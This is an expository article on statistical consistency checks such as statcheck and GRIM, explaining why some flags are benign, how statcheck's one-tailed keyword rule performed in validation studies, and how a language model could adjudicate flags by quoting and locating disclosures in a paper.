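# Using language models to decide whether statistical consistency flags in papers are real errors

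## What consistency checks flag, and why some flags are not errors

A statistical consistency check tests whether the numbers printed in a research paper can all be correct together. It doesn't need the study's data. Many results in psychology and neighbouring fields are reported as small groups of numbers that determine one another, so anyone with the right formula can recompute one number from the rest and compare the result with the printed value. The program Statcheck does this for the results of significance tests, and the GRIM test, which needs no more than a pocket calculator, does it for averages.

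A flag is a consistency check's report that two or more numbers in a paper disagree. Often a printed number is wrong because someone mistyped it, copied it from the wrong table or adjusted it on purpose. This is a real error, whatever the cause. In other cases the mismatch is a benign discrepancy, because the authors followed a legitimate procedure that the checker's formula leaves out or because the checker relied on an assumption that does not hold for that paper. A disclosure is a statement in the paper, its footnotes or its supplement that could explain a flag.

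An adjudicator, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), either upholds each flag as a real error or dismisses it as benign. Upholding a benign discrepancy accuses authors of a mistake they did not make. If the adjudicator dismisses a real error, a wrong number stays in the literature, along with a mistaken explanation of the discrepancy.

### The numbers in a significance test

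Suppose researchers give a sleeping pill to 16 people and a dummy pill to 16 others, and the people on the real pill sleep longer on average. To judge whether this might be luck, the researchers divide the difference between the two averages by an estimate of how much such a difference would vary by chance from one sample to the next. The result is a test statistic called *t*. The test also has a number called the degrees of freedom, which measures how much independent information went into the estimate of chance variation. For two groups compared in this way, it is the number of people minus two, so 30.

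A standard formula calculates the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the pill had no effect. Researchers in many fields conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below .05. Psychologists would write the sleeping-pill result as t(30) = 1.96, p = .059. Other tests use other statistics, such as *F* for comparing several averages and χ² for comparing counts, but in each case the statistic and its degrees of freedom determine the p-value.

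The p-value also depends on whether the test is two-tailed or one-tailed. A two-tailed test counts extreme differences in either direction, so much shorter sleep would be as surprising as much longer sleep. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted, and when the data go that way, its p-value is half as large. Here it would be .030 instead of .059, so the same data can fall on either side of the .05 threshold. The expression "t(30) = 1.96" doesn't show which test the researchers used.

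### How statcheck works

Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten wrote statcheck, a package for the statistical programming language R. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran it on 30,717 articles and described its four steps: convert, extract, recompute, and compare.

The program converts an article from PDF or HTML to plain text, then extracts every result that closely matches the reporting format of the American Psychological Association (APA), for example "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001". It misses results that have an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value. It also misses most results in tables, which seldom give all the necessary numbers side by side. According to the FAQ page of statcheck's web version, the program misses results written with square brackets instead of round ones, and it detects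 about 60% of the significance tests in typical psychology journals.

Statcheck recomputes the p-value for each extracted result from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom. It treats a t-test as two-tailed unless an option allowing for one-tailed tests is on.

The comparison has to allow for rounding, because authors print test statistics to one or two decimals. Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, gives the example of t(30) = 1.96. The true value may be anywhere from 1.955 to just under 1.965, which gives p-values from about .0600 down to .0587, so statcheck accepts a printed p of .059 but flags one of .049. Coarser rounding widens the range of p-values that pass. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. A *t* of exactly 2.0 has a p-value of .055, which seems to contradict the reported p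 < .05, but the true *t* might have been as high as 2.05, with a p-value of .0498, so statcheck doesn't flag the result.

A mismatch that moves a result across the significance threshold, usually .05, is called a gross inconsistency. For example, "t(30) = 1.96, p = .049" is a gross inconsistency because the reported p-value is significant but the recomputed one is not.

The comparison doesn't show which number is wrong. The program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, notes that the mistake could just as well be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom as in the p-value. Nuijten and colleagues imagine an author who types "F(2,56) = 1.203, p < .001" when the statistic was 12.03. The program would flag this as a gross inconsistency even though the p-value is right. The typo is still a real error, and it matters because someone who later pools studies in a meta-analysis may compute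 the effect size from the wrong statistic.

### How the GRIM test works

Nicholas Brown and James Heathers devised the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) to check averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Whole numbers add up to a whole number, so the average of 30 answers must be a whole number divided by 30. A mean of 6.02 is therefore impossible for 30 answers, because a total of 180 gives 6.00 and the next possible total, 181, gives a mean that rounds to 6.03.

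The test works because the possible means are further apart (here by 1/30, or about .033) than one unit in the last printed decimal. With 100 or more answers, the gap is .01 or less, so every two-decimal mean is possible and GRIM cannot flag any of them. The published paper, *The GRIM Test*, started with 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could apply the test to 71. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 appeared to contain several.

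Statcheck takes its numbers from a single printed expression. GRIM needs a mean, its sample size and confirmation that the data are whole numbers, and these may be pages apart. In 2025, Pleunes still found no software that collected them automatically. A GRIM flag can therefore arise because someone paired a mean with the wrong sample size.

### Legitimate procedures that produce flags

One-tailed tests are the simplest case. If the sleeping-pill researchers had predicted longer sleep and tested only for that, they could correctly print t(30) = 1.96, p = .030. Statcheck assumes a two-tailed test by default, so it calculates .059 and flags a gross inconsistency. If the effect runs against the prediction, the correct one-tailed p-value is one minus half the two-tailed value, or about .970 in this example. According to its manual, statcheck wrongly flags such results even with its one-tailed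 option.

Corrections for multiple testing can also make the three numbers inconsistent. Each additional test raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which is about 14% for three independent tests at the .05 level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to .0167 for three tests. Many authors instead leave the threshold at .05 and multiply the p-value by three. A result of t(30) = 2.75, whose p-value is .01, then appears in the paper with p = .03. Pleunes calls this an incorrect adjustment. Nuijten and Polanin (2020), in *statcheck*, consider it equivalent to a Bonferroni correction, and they are right about significance, since p × 3 < .05 and p < .05/3 are the same condition. They still advise authors to divide the threshold, because this keeps the printed numbers consistent.

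Statcheck can flag a correct result when authors apply a sphericity correction. When researchers measure the same people under three or more conditions and compare the averages with an F-test, the usual formula assumes sphericity, which means that the difference between two conditions varies across people by the same amount for every pair of conditions. If this assumption fails, the formula gives p-values that are too small. The Greenhouse-Geisser and Huynh-Feldt corrections raise the p-value by multiplying both degrees of freedom by a factor, ε, that is normally below 1. Suppose that 21 people go through three conditions and that F(2, 40) = 3.50, which gives p = .040. The strongest correction possible for three conditions, ε = .5, reduces the degrees of freedom to 1 and 20 and raises the p-value to .076. Some authors print the corrected p-value beside the original degrees of freedom, as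 in "F(2, 40) = 3.50, p = .076". Statcheck then recomputes the p-value as .040 and flags a gross inconsistency, although the authors applied the correction properly and drew the more cautious conclusion.

Nuijten and Polanin also describe the reverse, in which authors report corrected degrees of freedom with the uncorrected statistic and p-value. This is harder to excuse because, although the mention of a correction explains the flag, the reported p-value is the one the correction was meant to replace.

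GRIM produces false alarms of its own. Psychologists often measure an attitude with several questions and average each person's answers. If 30 people answer three questions each, the mean is calculated from 90 whole numbers, so it can be 6.02 (542/90), which would be impossible with only 30. Excluding participants can also cause false alarms. A method section may list 30 participants when the mean covers only the 28 who passed an attention check. A mean of 6.04 is possible for 28 answers but not for 30. Exclusions alone rarely cause false alarms in statcheck, because it uses the degrees of freedom printed beside the test.

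Some flags come from conventions built into the checker. Statcheck counts "p = .05" as a claim of significance. Nuijten and colleagues inspected 236 such results and found that the original authors had interpreted 94.3% of them as significant, so statcheck's assumption was wrong for about one in eighteen. Statcheck also flags "p = .000", which many statistics packages display for very small values. A p-value from these tests is never exactly zero, and the APA's rules call for "p < .001", so whether the flag counts as a real error depends on how strictly the reader applies the rule.

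Faulty text extraction differs from all of these because the paper contains no mismatch. Some publishers insert signs such as "<" and "=" as small images, which are lost when software converts the PDF to text. According to the FAQ page of statcheck's web version, conversion can lead to wrongly flagged results. If a decimal point is lost, the program checks a number that is not in the paper. No disclosure in the paper can explain such a flag, and an adjudicator working from the same damaged text will not find an explanation there. The remedy is to check the original page or to start from the HTML version, which Nuijten and Polanin recommend as more reliable.

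| Cause of the flag | Check affected | Where a paper would disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| One-tailed test | statcheck | With the hypotheses or the analysis plan, beside the result, or in a footnote |
| p-value multiplied for multiple testing | statcheck | In the paragraph on statistical analysis, or in the note under a table of comparisons |
| Sphericity correction with uncorrected degrees of freedom | statcheck | At the start of the results section, or in a footnote to the first repeated-measures test |
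| Multi-item scale | GRIM | In the description of the measures, which gives the number of questions |
| Exclusions or missing answers | GRIM | In the description of the participants, in table notes, or in the supplement |
| Faulty text extraction | statcheck, and GRIM where software collects the numbers | Nowhere |

### How common flags and benign causes are

Nuijten and colleagues extracted 258,105 test results from eight psychology journals and found 9.7% of them inconsistent and 1.4% grossly inconsistent. Of the 16,695 articles with usable results, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistency and 12.9% at least one gross inconsistency. Seven earlier studies, which differed in field and in the results they counted, had found between 4.3% and 14.3% of results inconsistent. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results presented as significant (1.56%) than among those presented as nonsignificant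 (0.97%). The researchers interpreted this as a possible bias towards significant findings, though they could not tell how it arose.

Inconsistencies are also common outside psychology. In *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, Etemady and Roettger used statcheck to retrieve 82,991 tests from articles published from 2000 to 2023, and found at least one inconsistency in 49% of the articles with significance tests. Of the 87 meta-analyses with results in APA format that Nuijten and Polanin checked, 39.1% had an inconsistency and 8% had a gross one. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared two journals that had adopted statcheck in peer review with two matched journals that had not, across more than 7,000 articles, and found that adopting it was related to a steep decline in inconsistencies.

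All of these are counts of flags. How many of the flags have a benign cause is a separate matter, and the estimates have shifted. In 2015 Nuijten and colleagues searched their 30,717 articles for the word "Bonferroni", found it in 96 of them (0.3%), and concluded that corrections were too rare to distort the totals. The same five researchers revised that view in *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). Corrections turned out to be more prevalent than they had thought, although still not the reason for the high rate of inconsistencies. Pleunes reproduces the counts behind this conclusion, which cover a set of articles for each of five corrections. (Tukey's and Scheffé's methods are further ways of allowing for many comparisons.)

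| Correction | Results extracted | Inconsistent | Associated with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse-Geisser | 1,646 | 198 | 66 (33.3%) |
| Huynh-Feldt | 769 | 73 | 14 (19.2%) |
| Bonferroni | 1,108 | 184 | 17 (9.2%) |
| Tukey | 1,185 | 208 | 0 |
| Scheffé | 898 | 135 | 0 |
| Total | 5,606 | 798 | 97 (12.2%) |

Sphericity corrections account for 80 of the 97 cases, and multiplied p-values, the textbook example of a mismatch that isn't an error, account for only 17. Removing all 97 would still leave 701 inconsistent results among 5,606, or 12.5%. This is above the 9.7% that the researchers had found across the eight journals, which supports their conclusion. The 97 cases are 12.2% of all the inconsistent results, but that share is less informative because it depends on the mix of articles. A collection with more repeated-measures experiments would give a higher figure.

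Pleunes infers from the table that most inconsistencies are mistakes by the authors. The counts do not establish that, because they don't account for one-tailed tests, faulty extraction or the program's own conventions. One-tailed tests seem to cause more flags in some literatures than in others. *Inconsistencies in Reported p Values in Spanish Journals of Psychology*, a study of correlation coefficients, found negligible use of one-tailed tests and corrections. In the articles that the 2017 researchers used to measure statcheck's accuracy, one-tailed tests caused a sizeable share of the false alarms.

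### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Researchers evaluate a checker by comparing its output with human judgements, called reference verdicts. The 2017 validity study used verdicts from Jelte Wicherts and colleagues, who had extracted and checked by hand all 1,120 complete significant results in 48 psychology articles. Statcheck detected 685 of these, or 61.2%. Pleunes gives the following counts for statcheck's default settings:

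| | Real error according to the hand check | Correct according to the hand check |
|---|---|---|
| statcheck flagged it | 34 | 26 |
| statcheck did not flag it | 0 | 625 |

The checker flagged all 34 real errors, a sensitivity of 100%. It left 625 of the 651 correct results unflagged, a specificity of 96.0%. 34 of its 60 flags marked real errors, a precision of 57%.

The same measures apply to an adjudicator. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors that it upholds, its specificity is the share of benign discrepancies that it dismisses, and its precision is the share of upheld flags that are real errors. An adjudicator that upheld all 60 flags would have a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 0% and a precision of 57%.

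The study's abstract reports sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy, which ranged from 96.2% to 99.9% depending on settings. Precision, the share of flags that are real errors, can be calculated from the counts and matters most to someone checking a list of flags. At a specificity of 96%, statcheck flagged 4% of correct results. Because correct results outnumbered real errors by 19 to 1 in this sample, those false flags were nearly as numerous as the flags on real errors. Overall accuracy obscures this problem because a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 651 of the 685 results, or 95.0%.

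The 57% figure is rough. It rests on 60 flags from articles in two journals. Treating the flags as independent gives a margin of error from about 44% to 68%, but flags from the same article are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The sample also contained only results that the authors had reported as significant. Sensitivity covers only the results that statcheck extracted, so any real errors among the 435 others do not lower it.

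Of the 26 false alarms, 11 were Huynh-Feldt corrections printed with uncorrected degrees of freedom, eight were one-tailed tests, and seven were p-values printed as .000. The researchers also scored statcheck by a stricter standard that counted the Huynh-Feldt cases and the .000 values as real errors. The same 60 flags then split into 52 real errors and eight false alarms, a precision of 87%. (The researchers later corrected the table for this stricter analysis after Pleunes recalculated it and wrote to them. For the run with the one-tailed option on, they had printed five false alarms where their percentages implied one.) Eighteen of the 60 verdicts thus depended on whether numbers that disagree as printed count as an error when the procedure was sound or the software had rounded a value to zero. Any precision figure for statcheck, or for an adjudicator working through its flags, depends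 on how the people who set the reference verdicts judged such cases.

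## The keyword rule that statcheck uses to excuse one-tailed tests

Statcheck has an optional setting that dismisses some of its own flags. With the setting on, the program searches the article for a few words that suggest one-tailed testing. If it finds one, it accepts every result that would be consistent as a one-tailed test. This keyword rule is about the simplest possible way to decide whether a disclosure in the article explains a flag. It takes almost no computation, and statcheck's developers have scored it against human judgements on published articles, so it is the natural baseline for a language model that does the same job.

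### How the rule works

According to *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, the program dismisses a flag when "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in the text and the flagged result would be consistent if the test were one-tailed. The manual gives the example of t(48) = 1.82, p < .05 in a text that says all tests were one-tailed. The two-tailed p-value is .075, so statcheck normally flags a gross inconsistency. With the rule on, it finds the keyword, halves the p-value to about .037 and accepts the result. The rule is off by default, but users can turn it on with the OneTailedTxt setting in the R package or a checkbox in the web version.

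Pleunes works through a closer case, t(18) = 2.09, p < .05. Because of rounding, the true *t* may be from 2.085 to just under 2.095, which gives two-tailed p-values from about .0516 down to .0506. All are above .05, so statcheck flags a gross inconsistency. Halving them gives about .0258 to .0253, which agrees with the printed "p < .05". If any of the keywords appears anywhere in the article, statcheck dismisses the flag.

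A match after halving is weaker evidence of a one-tailed test when the paper reports "p < .05" than when it reports an exact value. If the authors had given the p-value to three decimals, only .025 or .026 would have passed, and a mistyped number would seldom match either by chance. But with 18 degrees of freedom, every *t* from about 1.73 to 2.10 has a two-tailed p-value between .05 and .10, and halving makes all of them consistent with "p < .05". If an author runs a two-tailed test, narrowly misses significance and prints "p < .05" anyway, the halved value will always fit, so statcheck's verdict depends entirely on whether the keyword appears.

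### What the rule dismissed in the 2017 validation

*The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies*, by statcheck's developers, compares the program's flags on the same 685 hand-checked results with the rule off and on. Turning the rule on reduced the number of real errors flagged from 34 to 29 and the number of false alarms from 26 to 19. Because the rule can only remove flags, it dismissed 12: seven benign discrepancies and five real errors. Those five are wrongful dismissals, meaning real errors that an adjudicator explains away.

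| Scoring | Flags with the rule off | Flags with the rule on | Flags that the rule removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 34 real errors, 26 false alarms | 29 real errors, 19 false alarms | 5 real errors, 7 false alarms |
| Strict | 52 real errors, 8 false alarms | 47 real errors, 1 false alarm | 5 real errors, 7 false alarms |
| Gross inconsistencies only | 8 real errors, 6 false alarms | 7 real errors, 0 false alarms | 1 real error, 6 false alarms |

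On the main scoring, the rule upheld 29 of 34 real errors (85% sensitivity) and dismissed seven of 26 benign discrepancies (27% specificity). Upholding every flag would have given the right verdict on 34 of the 60 flags, with a precision of 57%. The rule raised these figures only to 36 and 60%. It avoided seven false accusations but missed five real errors, so it does more harm than good if missing a real error is more than 1.4 times as bad as making a false accusation.

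The specificity is so low because 18 of the 26 benign discrepancies were Huynh-Feldt corrections or p-values printed as .000, which had nothing to do with one-tailed tests. The strict scoring counts those 18 as real errors, leaving only the eight one-tailed tests as false alarms. It is therefore the fairer test of a rule that only tries to excuse one-tailed tests. The rule dismissed seven of the eight, which raised precision from 87% to 98%. Pleunes attributes the remaining one to a rounding error in the part of the program that handles one-tailed tests. However, five of the rule's 12 dismissals were wrong under the strict scoring. With so few cases, the margin of error on that share runs from about 19% to 68%.

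The rule did best on gross inconsistencies, where it correctly dismissed all six false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of the eight real errors. If those six false alarms are among the seven benign flags in the main scoring, the rule's other five dismissals were four real errors and one benign discrepancy. Leaving the rule off would have been better for flags that did not affect significance. The counts are too small to settle this, but they suggest researchers should score an adjudicator separately on gross and minor inconsistencies.

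The results for gross inconsistencies are also the source of the 99.9% at the top of statcheck's reported accuracy range. With the rule on, statcheck classified 684 of 685 results correctly. A program that never flagged a gross inconsistency would have classified 677 correctly, or 98.8%.

These counts come from statcheck version 1.2.2, and the rule has changed since, according to the release notes on R-universe, a site that hosts R packages. In older versions, when a paper reported a p-value as an inequality, the rule worked only for "p < .05". Version 1.3.2 extended it to other thresholds, so it can now dismiss flags on claims such as "p < .01" that it would have kept in the validation. Version 1.4.0, from January 2023, replaced halving the p-value with calculating a one-tailed value that allows for rounding. That change may have fixed the rounding error, but it doesn't make the rule check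 whether the keyword refers to the flagged result.

### Why a keyword is weak evidence

The keyword may belong to a different analysis. As Pleunes points out, statcheck searches the whole paper, not just the text around the result. Suppose an article uses a one-tailed test in a pilot study and two-tailed tests everywhere else, and its main experiment reports t(18) = 2.09, p < .05. Statcheck dismisses the flag on that result because of a word about the pilot study. One mention can excuse every flag in the article, so a long paper with several experiments gives the rule more chances to excuse a real error.

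The keyword may not refer to a one-tailed test. The program's search ignores capitalization and accepts a keyword inside a longer word, so "bidirectional" and "nondirectional" both match "directional". Researchers normally test a nondirectional hypothesis with a two-tailed test, but the rule treats "nondirectional" as evidence of a one-tailed test. It also treats a sentence such as "we did not use one-tailed tests" as evidence of one. According to the release notes on R-universe, the program searched for "sided", which also occurs in "two-sided", until version 1.0.2 narrowed the search to "one-sided".

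The rule also misses disclosures that use other words. Authors may write "1-tailed" or "one-tail test", or explain that they halved the p-values because they had predicted the direction of the effect. If none of the three keywords appears elsewhere in the article, statcheck keeps the flag.

Older versions could apply the one-tailed explanation to tests that have no one-tailed form. In example output in the manual, the program marks F(2, 65) = 3.02, p < .05, with a recomputed p-value of .0557, as a possible one-tailed test. An F-test with these degrees of freedom typically compares three averages, which can differ in many patterns, so there is no single opposite direction to exclude. Its p-value already comes from one tail of the *F* distribution, so halving it is unjustified. Version 1.4.0 should have fixed this, because its new calculation uses the area under one tail of the appropriate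 distribution.

Statcheck's full output lists separately whether a result would fit a one-tailed test and whether a keyword occurs in the text. When both are true, the manual treats this as a good indication that some or all of the tests are one-tailed, and elsewhere it advises users to check the article itself. That advice is sound, because users can find the relevant flags from the two columns and then read the passage to see which test the keyword describes. Pleunes's language-model version of statcheck attempts to decide this for each result separately, an approach that avoids the rule's main fault.

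### Schmidt's criticism and the authors' reply

In 2016 the statcheck project was scanning thousands of psychology articles and posting reports on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. Two of these reports concerned articles by Thomas Schmidt, an experimental psychologist at the University of Kaiserslautern. Schmidt compared the reports with his own results and sharply criticized statcheck's accuracy in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016).

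In one article, statcheck read 86 of 98 tests and flagged 18, of which four were real errors and 14 were false alarms. In the other, it read 51 of 82 tests and flagged 17, of which one was a real error. Five of the 35 flags across both articles therefore marked real errors, a precision of 14%. Most of the false alarms in the first article arose because Schmidt and his co-authors printed Huynh-Feldt-corrected p-values beside the original degrees of freedom. For example, they reported F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053, but statcheck recomputed the p-value as .038 and listed the result among the errors that might change significance.

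The keyword rule was on for that scan, but it could not have excused results with a sphericity correction. A one-tailed test in the predicted direction makes the printed p-value smaller than the recomputed one, whereas a sphericity correction makes it larger. Schmidt cites the psychologist Daniël Lakens's reanalysis of the quarter of a million results that Nuijten and colleagues had collected. In about a third of the mismatches, the printed p-value was higher than the recomputed one. The keyword rule cannot dismiss any of these, which include the corrected results that Schmidt was worried about.

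Schmidt argued more broadly that statcheck can favor the wrong papers. It flags papers that apply a sphericity correction but print the original degrees of freedom, and passes papers that omit a necessary correction, because their printed numbers agree. He also considered it customary to print the original degrees of freedom, because fractional ones make it harder to see which hypothesis the researchers tested. On this view, the main scoring correctly treats the 11 Huynh-Feldt cases in the validation study as false alarms, and the strict scoring is mistaken.

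Schmidt also doubted that corrections were as rare as the first statcheck paper had claimed. That paper reported finding the term "Huynh-Feldt" in only nine articles, or 0.03% of its collection, but two of the 49 articles in the hand-checked sample contained such corrections. If the true rate were 0.03%, the chance of finding two or more among 49 articles would be about one in 10,000. Schmidt concluded that the original count was probably wrong.

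According to Schmidt, Michèle Nuijten apologised by e-mail for the false alarms and confirmed that statcheck could not handle corrected p-values. In November 2016 she announced on PubPeer that she would search the articles again with more search terms. *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* concluded in 2017 that corrections do not explain the high overall rate of inconsistencies. This supports the estimate for psychology as a whole, but it does not resolve the complaint of an author with 14 false alarms in one article, because a cause can be minor across a literature and still account for most of the flags in a particular paper.

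In a postscript of November 2017, Schmidt used the new counts to criticize statcheck. He reported a precision of 60.4% under the main scoring with the keyword rule on, since 29 of 48 flags were right. Including the 435 tests in the sample that statcheck had failed to read, he estimated that it had missed 27 real errors in all. By that estimate it had found 29 of 56, a sensitivity of 51.8%. The sensitivity originally reported for the same settings was 85.3%.

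The estimate of 27 is the sum of the five real errors that the keyword rule wrongly dismissed and about 22 more expected among the 435 tests that statcheck did not read. That second figure is based on the error rate among the tests statcheck did read, where 34 of 685 (5.0%) were real errors. The rate among the unread tests could be higher if unusual formats come from more careless authors, or lower if they come from careful authors who added effect sizes. Because the hand check covered all 1,120 tests, someone with the original data could replace the estimate with a count.

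The same arithmetic separates the effect of the rule from that of poor extraction. With the rule off, the estimated sensitivity would be 61%, the share of tests that statcheck could read. The rule lowers it by about another nine percentage points. Strict scoring raises precision to 98%, but the estimated sensitivity only reaches about 55%, because most of the errors statcheck misses are in tests it never read.

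*statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (Nuijten, February 2018) repeats the accuracy range from the validity study. The web version of statcheck gives the same range and specifies that it applies to the classification of extracted results. Schmidt's figures are compatible with the validity study's because both come from the same counts with different denominators. The 60.4% matters most to an adjudicator because it describes the flags that remain after the keyword rule is applied. The 51.8% fairly describes how well statcheck finds errors in whole articles, but no adjudicator can improve it by reconsidering flags, because statcheck produces no flag for a test it did not extract.

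### Results that statcheck misses or misreads

Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested how well statcheck extracts results. He developed a competing program, get.stats, which extracts results in a wider range of formats. He gave statcheck 187 short texts, each containing a made-up result. Statcheck correctly processed all ten that were in formats it supports. It read none of another 21 that used other formats or contained typing errors, such as a semicolon in place of a comma, a missing comma, or a comma in a large number of degrees of freedom.

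The other 156 tested whether statcheck could tell one kind of statistic from another. Böschen used every capital and small letter as the label in results such as "A(12)=.3, p<.05", then did the same with a 2 or a superscript 2 after the letter. Statcheck treated 138 of the 156 as χ² tests. That is reasonable for a label such as "X2", which authors use for χ², but not for "R2", which usually stands for the share of variation that a statistical model explains. When statcheck treats R2(12) = .3 as a χ² value, it recomputes a p-value of almost 1 and flags a gross inconsistency.

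None of the 187 texts contained a keyword, so Böschen did not test the rule itself. His list also doesn't show how often these problems occur in real articles, because he chose the formats to expose weaknesses. It does identify a kind of flag that an adjudicator could easily get wrong. An adjudicator that receives only the extracted numbers will try to explain why a χ² test has the wrong p-value when the authors never ran a χ² test, so it also needs the original sentence.

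The missed formats matter because a user who sees no flag may assume that the result passed the check. Statcheck can usually still read and check a result with a mistyped number, but a punctuation error can make the whole result disappear from the output.

### A hand check in cyber security research

Groß (2020), in *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, tested statcheck outside psychology, on 114 published papers that reported experiments or surveys with computer users. Only 252 of their 1,775 results gave the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value that the program needs. Statcheck flagged 34 of the 252, ten of them as gross inconsistencies. Groß recalculated the p-values and read the surrounding text, including the hypotheses and any corrections the authors mentioned. He judged 29 of the flags to be real errors and five to be false alarms,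 a precision of 85%. He found no real errors among the 218 unflagged results.

Two of the false alarms were Shapiro-Wilk tests, which check whether data follow a normal distribution. They were reported in an unusual format, and statcheck misclassified them as χ² tests. Böschen later produced the same error with invented text. The other three were p-values with a correct, disclosed Bonferroni adjustment. An adjudicator that read the papers could have dismissed these three, but the keyword rule has no terms for multiple testing.

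The 85% precision Groß found is well above the 57% to 60% from psychology. He attributes the difference from Schmidt's experience to the simple tests and rare corrections in his field. Real errors were also more common in his sample (11.5% of the results statcheck read, against 5.0% in the psychology sample), which by itself raises precision. With Groß's rate of false alarms but only 5.0% real errors, precision would have been about 70%. The reference verdicts came from one person, who discloses that statcheck had flagged one of his own papers in the sample.

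The keyword rule can also excuse one-tailed tests that a paper never declared. Groß counted seven one-tailed tests that statcheck recognised correctly. In three of these the authors had stated one-tailed hypotheses, but in three others they had used one-tailed results without saying so. His coding scheme lists an undeclared one-tailed test as an error by the authors, and *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do* includes it among the common sources of inconsistencies. The halved p-value fits in such a case, and the guess that the authors used a one-tailed test may well be right, but readers can't know whether the authors chose it before they saw the data. Anyone setting reference verdicts has to decide whether a correct guess is enough to dismiss the flag or whether the paper must disclose the one-tailed test.

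## How a model searches a paper for an explanation

A language model can read the sentence that contains "one-tailed" and work out which test it describes, which statcheck's keyword rule cannot do. The model needs the right parts of the paper and has to answer in a form that someone can check. The hardest part is deciding which results a disclosure applies to.

### From flag to verdict

The search starts from the flag. The checker gives the model the printed numbers, the recomputed value, the assumption behind it (for example, that the test was two-tailed), and the full sentence containing the result, with its section heading. The model needs the sentence in case the checker misread the result. For a GRIM flag, it also needs the sentence that gave the sample size.

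A program then gathers the passages where authors describe their procedures, along with each passage's heading and page number. These passages come from the methods and analysis sections, table notes, footnotes, the supplement and any preregistration (a dated plan that researchers file before collecting data). A preregistration is especially useful for one-tailed tests because it can show that the authors chose the direction before they saw the results. But researchers sometimes depart from their plans, so a planned one-tailed test explains a flag only if the authors ran it.

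Some systems read only part of each paper. *VILLA* (2026), which describes a system for retrieving information from scientific literature, used only the text of each paper's main sections in its full-text comparison and left out the supplement. An adjudicator built the same way would miss any correction that appears only in the supplement.

The model now looks for disclosures in the gathered text. The direction of the mismatch narrows the search. A printed p-value about half the recomputed value points to a one-tailed test, and a printed p-value above the recomputed value points to a correction.

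The model quotes each disclosure it finds and gives its location. *Not Search, But Scan* (2026), a test of whether models can find errors in academic papers, required every contradiction it generated between two papers to include a page number and a quotation of 10 to 20 words from each. Together, the quotations had to demonstrate the conflict. An adjudicator can likewise quote both the disclosure and the flagged result. Alternatively, the sentences can be numbered so that the model returns only the numbers. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a project on exaggerated claims in papers, did this to reduce the risk that models would make up text while copying it. With either method, a simple program can confirm that the cited sentence exists, which catches invented disclosures but not real ones that the model has misapplied.

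Finally, the model decides whether the disclosure covers the flagged test and returns a structured verdict, with separate fields for the decision, the quotations, their locations and the reason. It dismisses the flag if a disclosure covers the test and a recalculation confirms that the numbers fit. It upholds the flag if it has searched all the relevant material and nothing in it covers the test. If material is missing or the wording is ambiguous, it returns "unresolved" and names what it would need to decide, such as a particular supplementary table.

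### Whether a disclosure covers the flagged test

Suppose a paper reports two studies of background sound and memory. In Study 1, 40 people learn a list of words, half of them in silence and half with people chatting in the background. The authors write that they expected chatter to harm recall and therefore used a one-tailed test. They report t(38) = 2.20, p = .017. In Study 2, 60 people learn the list either in silence or with music. The authors call the effect of music an open question and report t(58) = 1.80, p = .039.

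Statcheck recomputes the p-values as .034 and .077 and flags both results, the second as a gross inconsistency. With the keyword rule on, it dismisses both flags, because "one-tailed" appears in the paper and both printed values are correct for one-tailed tests. A model that reads the passages should dismiss the flag in Study 1 but uphold the one in Study 2, even though halving the recomputed p-value matches the printed one to the last digit. Study 2 had no directional hypothesis, so there was no basis for a one-tailed test, and the two-tailed result is not significant.

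To get this right, the model needs the sentence about the one-tailed test, the heading that places it in Study 1, and the sentence in Study 2 about the open question. The words "we therefore used a one-tailed test" don't identify the study on their own.

Small changes in wording would change the verdict. Suppose instead that the authors of Study 2 had written nothing about their expectations:

| What the authors write elsewhere | Does it cover the test in Study 2? | Verdict on the Study 2 flag |
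|---|---|---|
| "In Study 1 we used a one-tailed test" | No | Uphold, if the search covered the whole paper, the supplement and any preregistration |
| "Study 2 used the same analysis as Study 1" | Yes, by reference | Dismiss, if the numbers fit |
| "All tests are one-tailed", in a section that applies to both studies | Yes | Dismiss, if the numbers fit |
| "We used one-tailed tests for directional hypotheses" | Only if Study 2 had a directional hypothesis | Unresolved, unless another passage gives the hypothesis |
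| "Table S2 lists the one-tailed tests", with the supplement missing | Unknown | Unresolved |

The second row shows why a model can't ignore the rest of the paper. Authors often describe a procedure once and refer back to it, so a rule limited to disclosures in the flagged study would misclassify many benign discrepancies as real errors.

A disclosure from the right study may still concern a different test. "We applied the Greenhouse-Geisser correction where necessary" can explain a flag only on an effect with three or more repeated conditions. With two conditions there is only one difference to consider, so the sphericity assumption cannot fail and the correction changes nothing. The sentence therefore cannot explain a flag on F(1, 20). Similarly, correcting pairwise comparisons for multiple testing does not explain a mismatch in the overall F-test that came before them.

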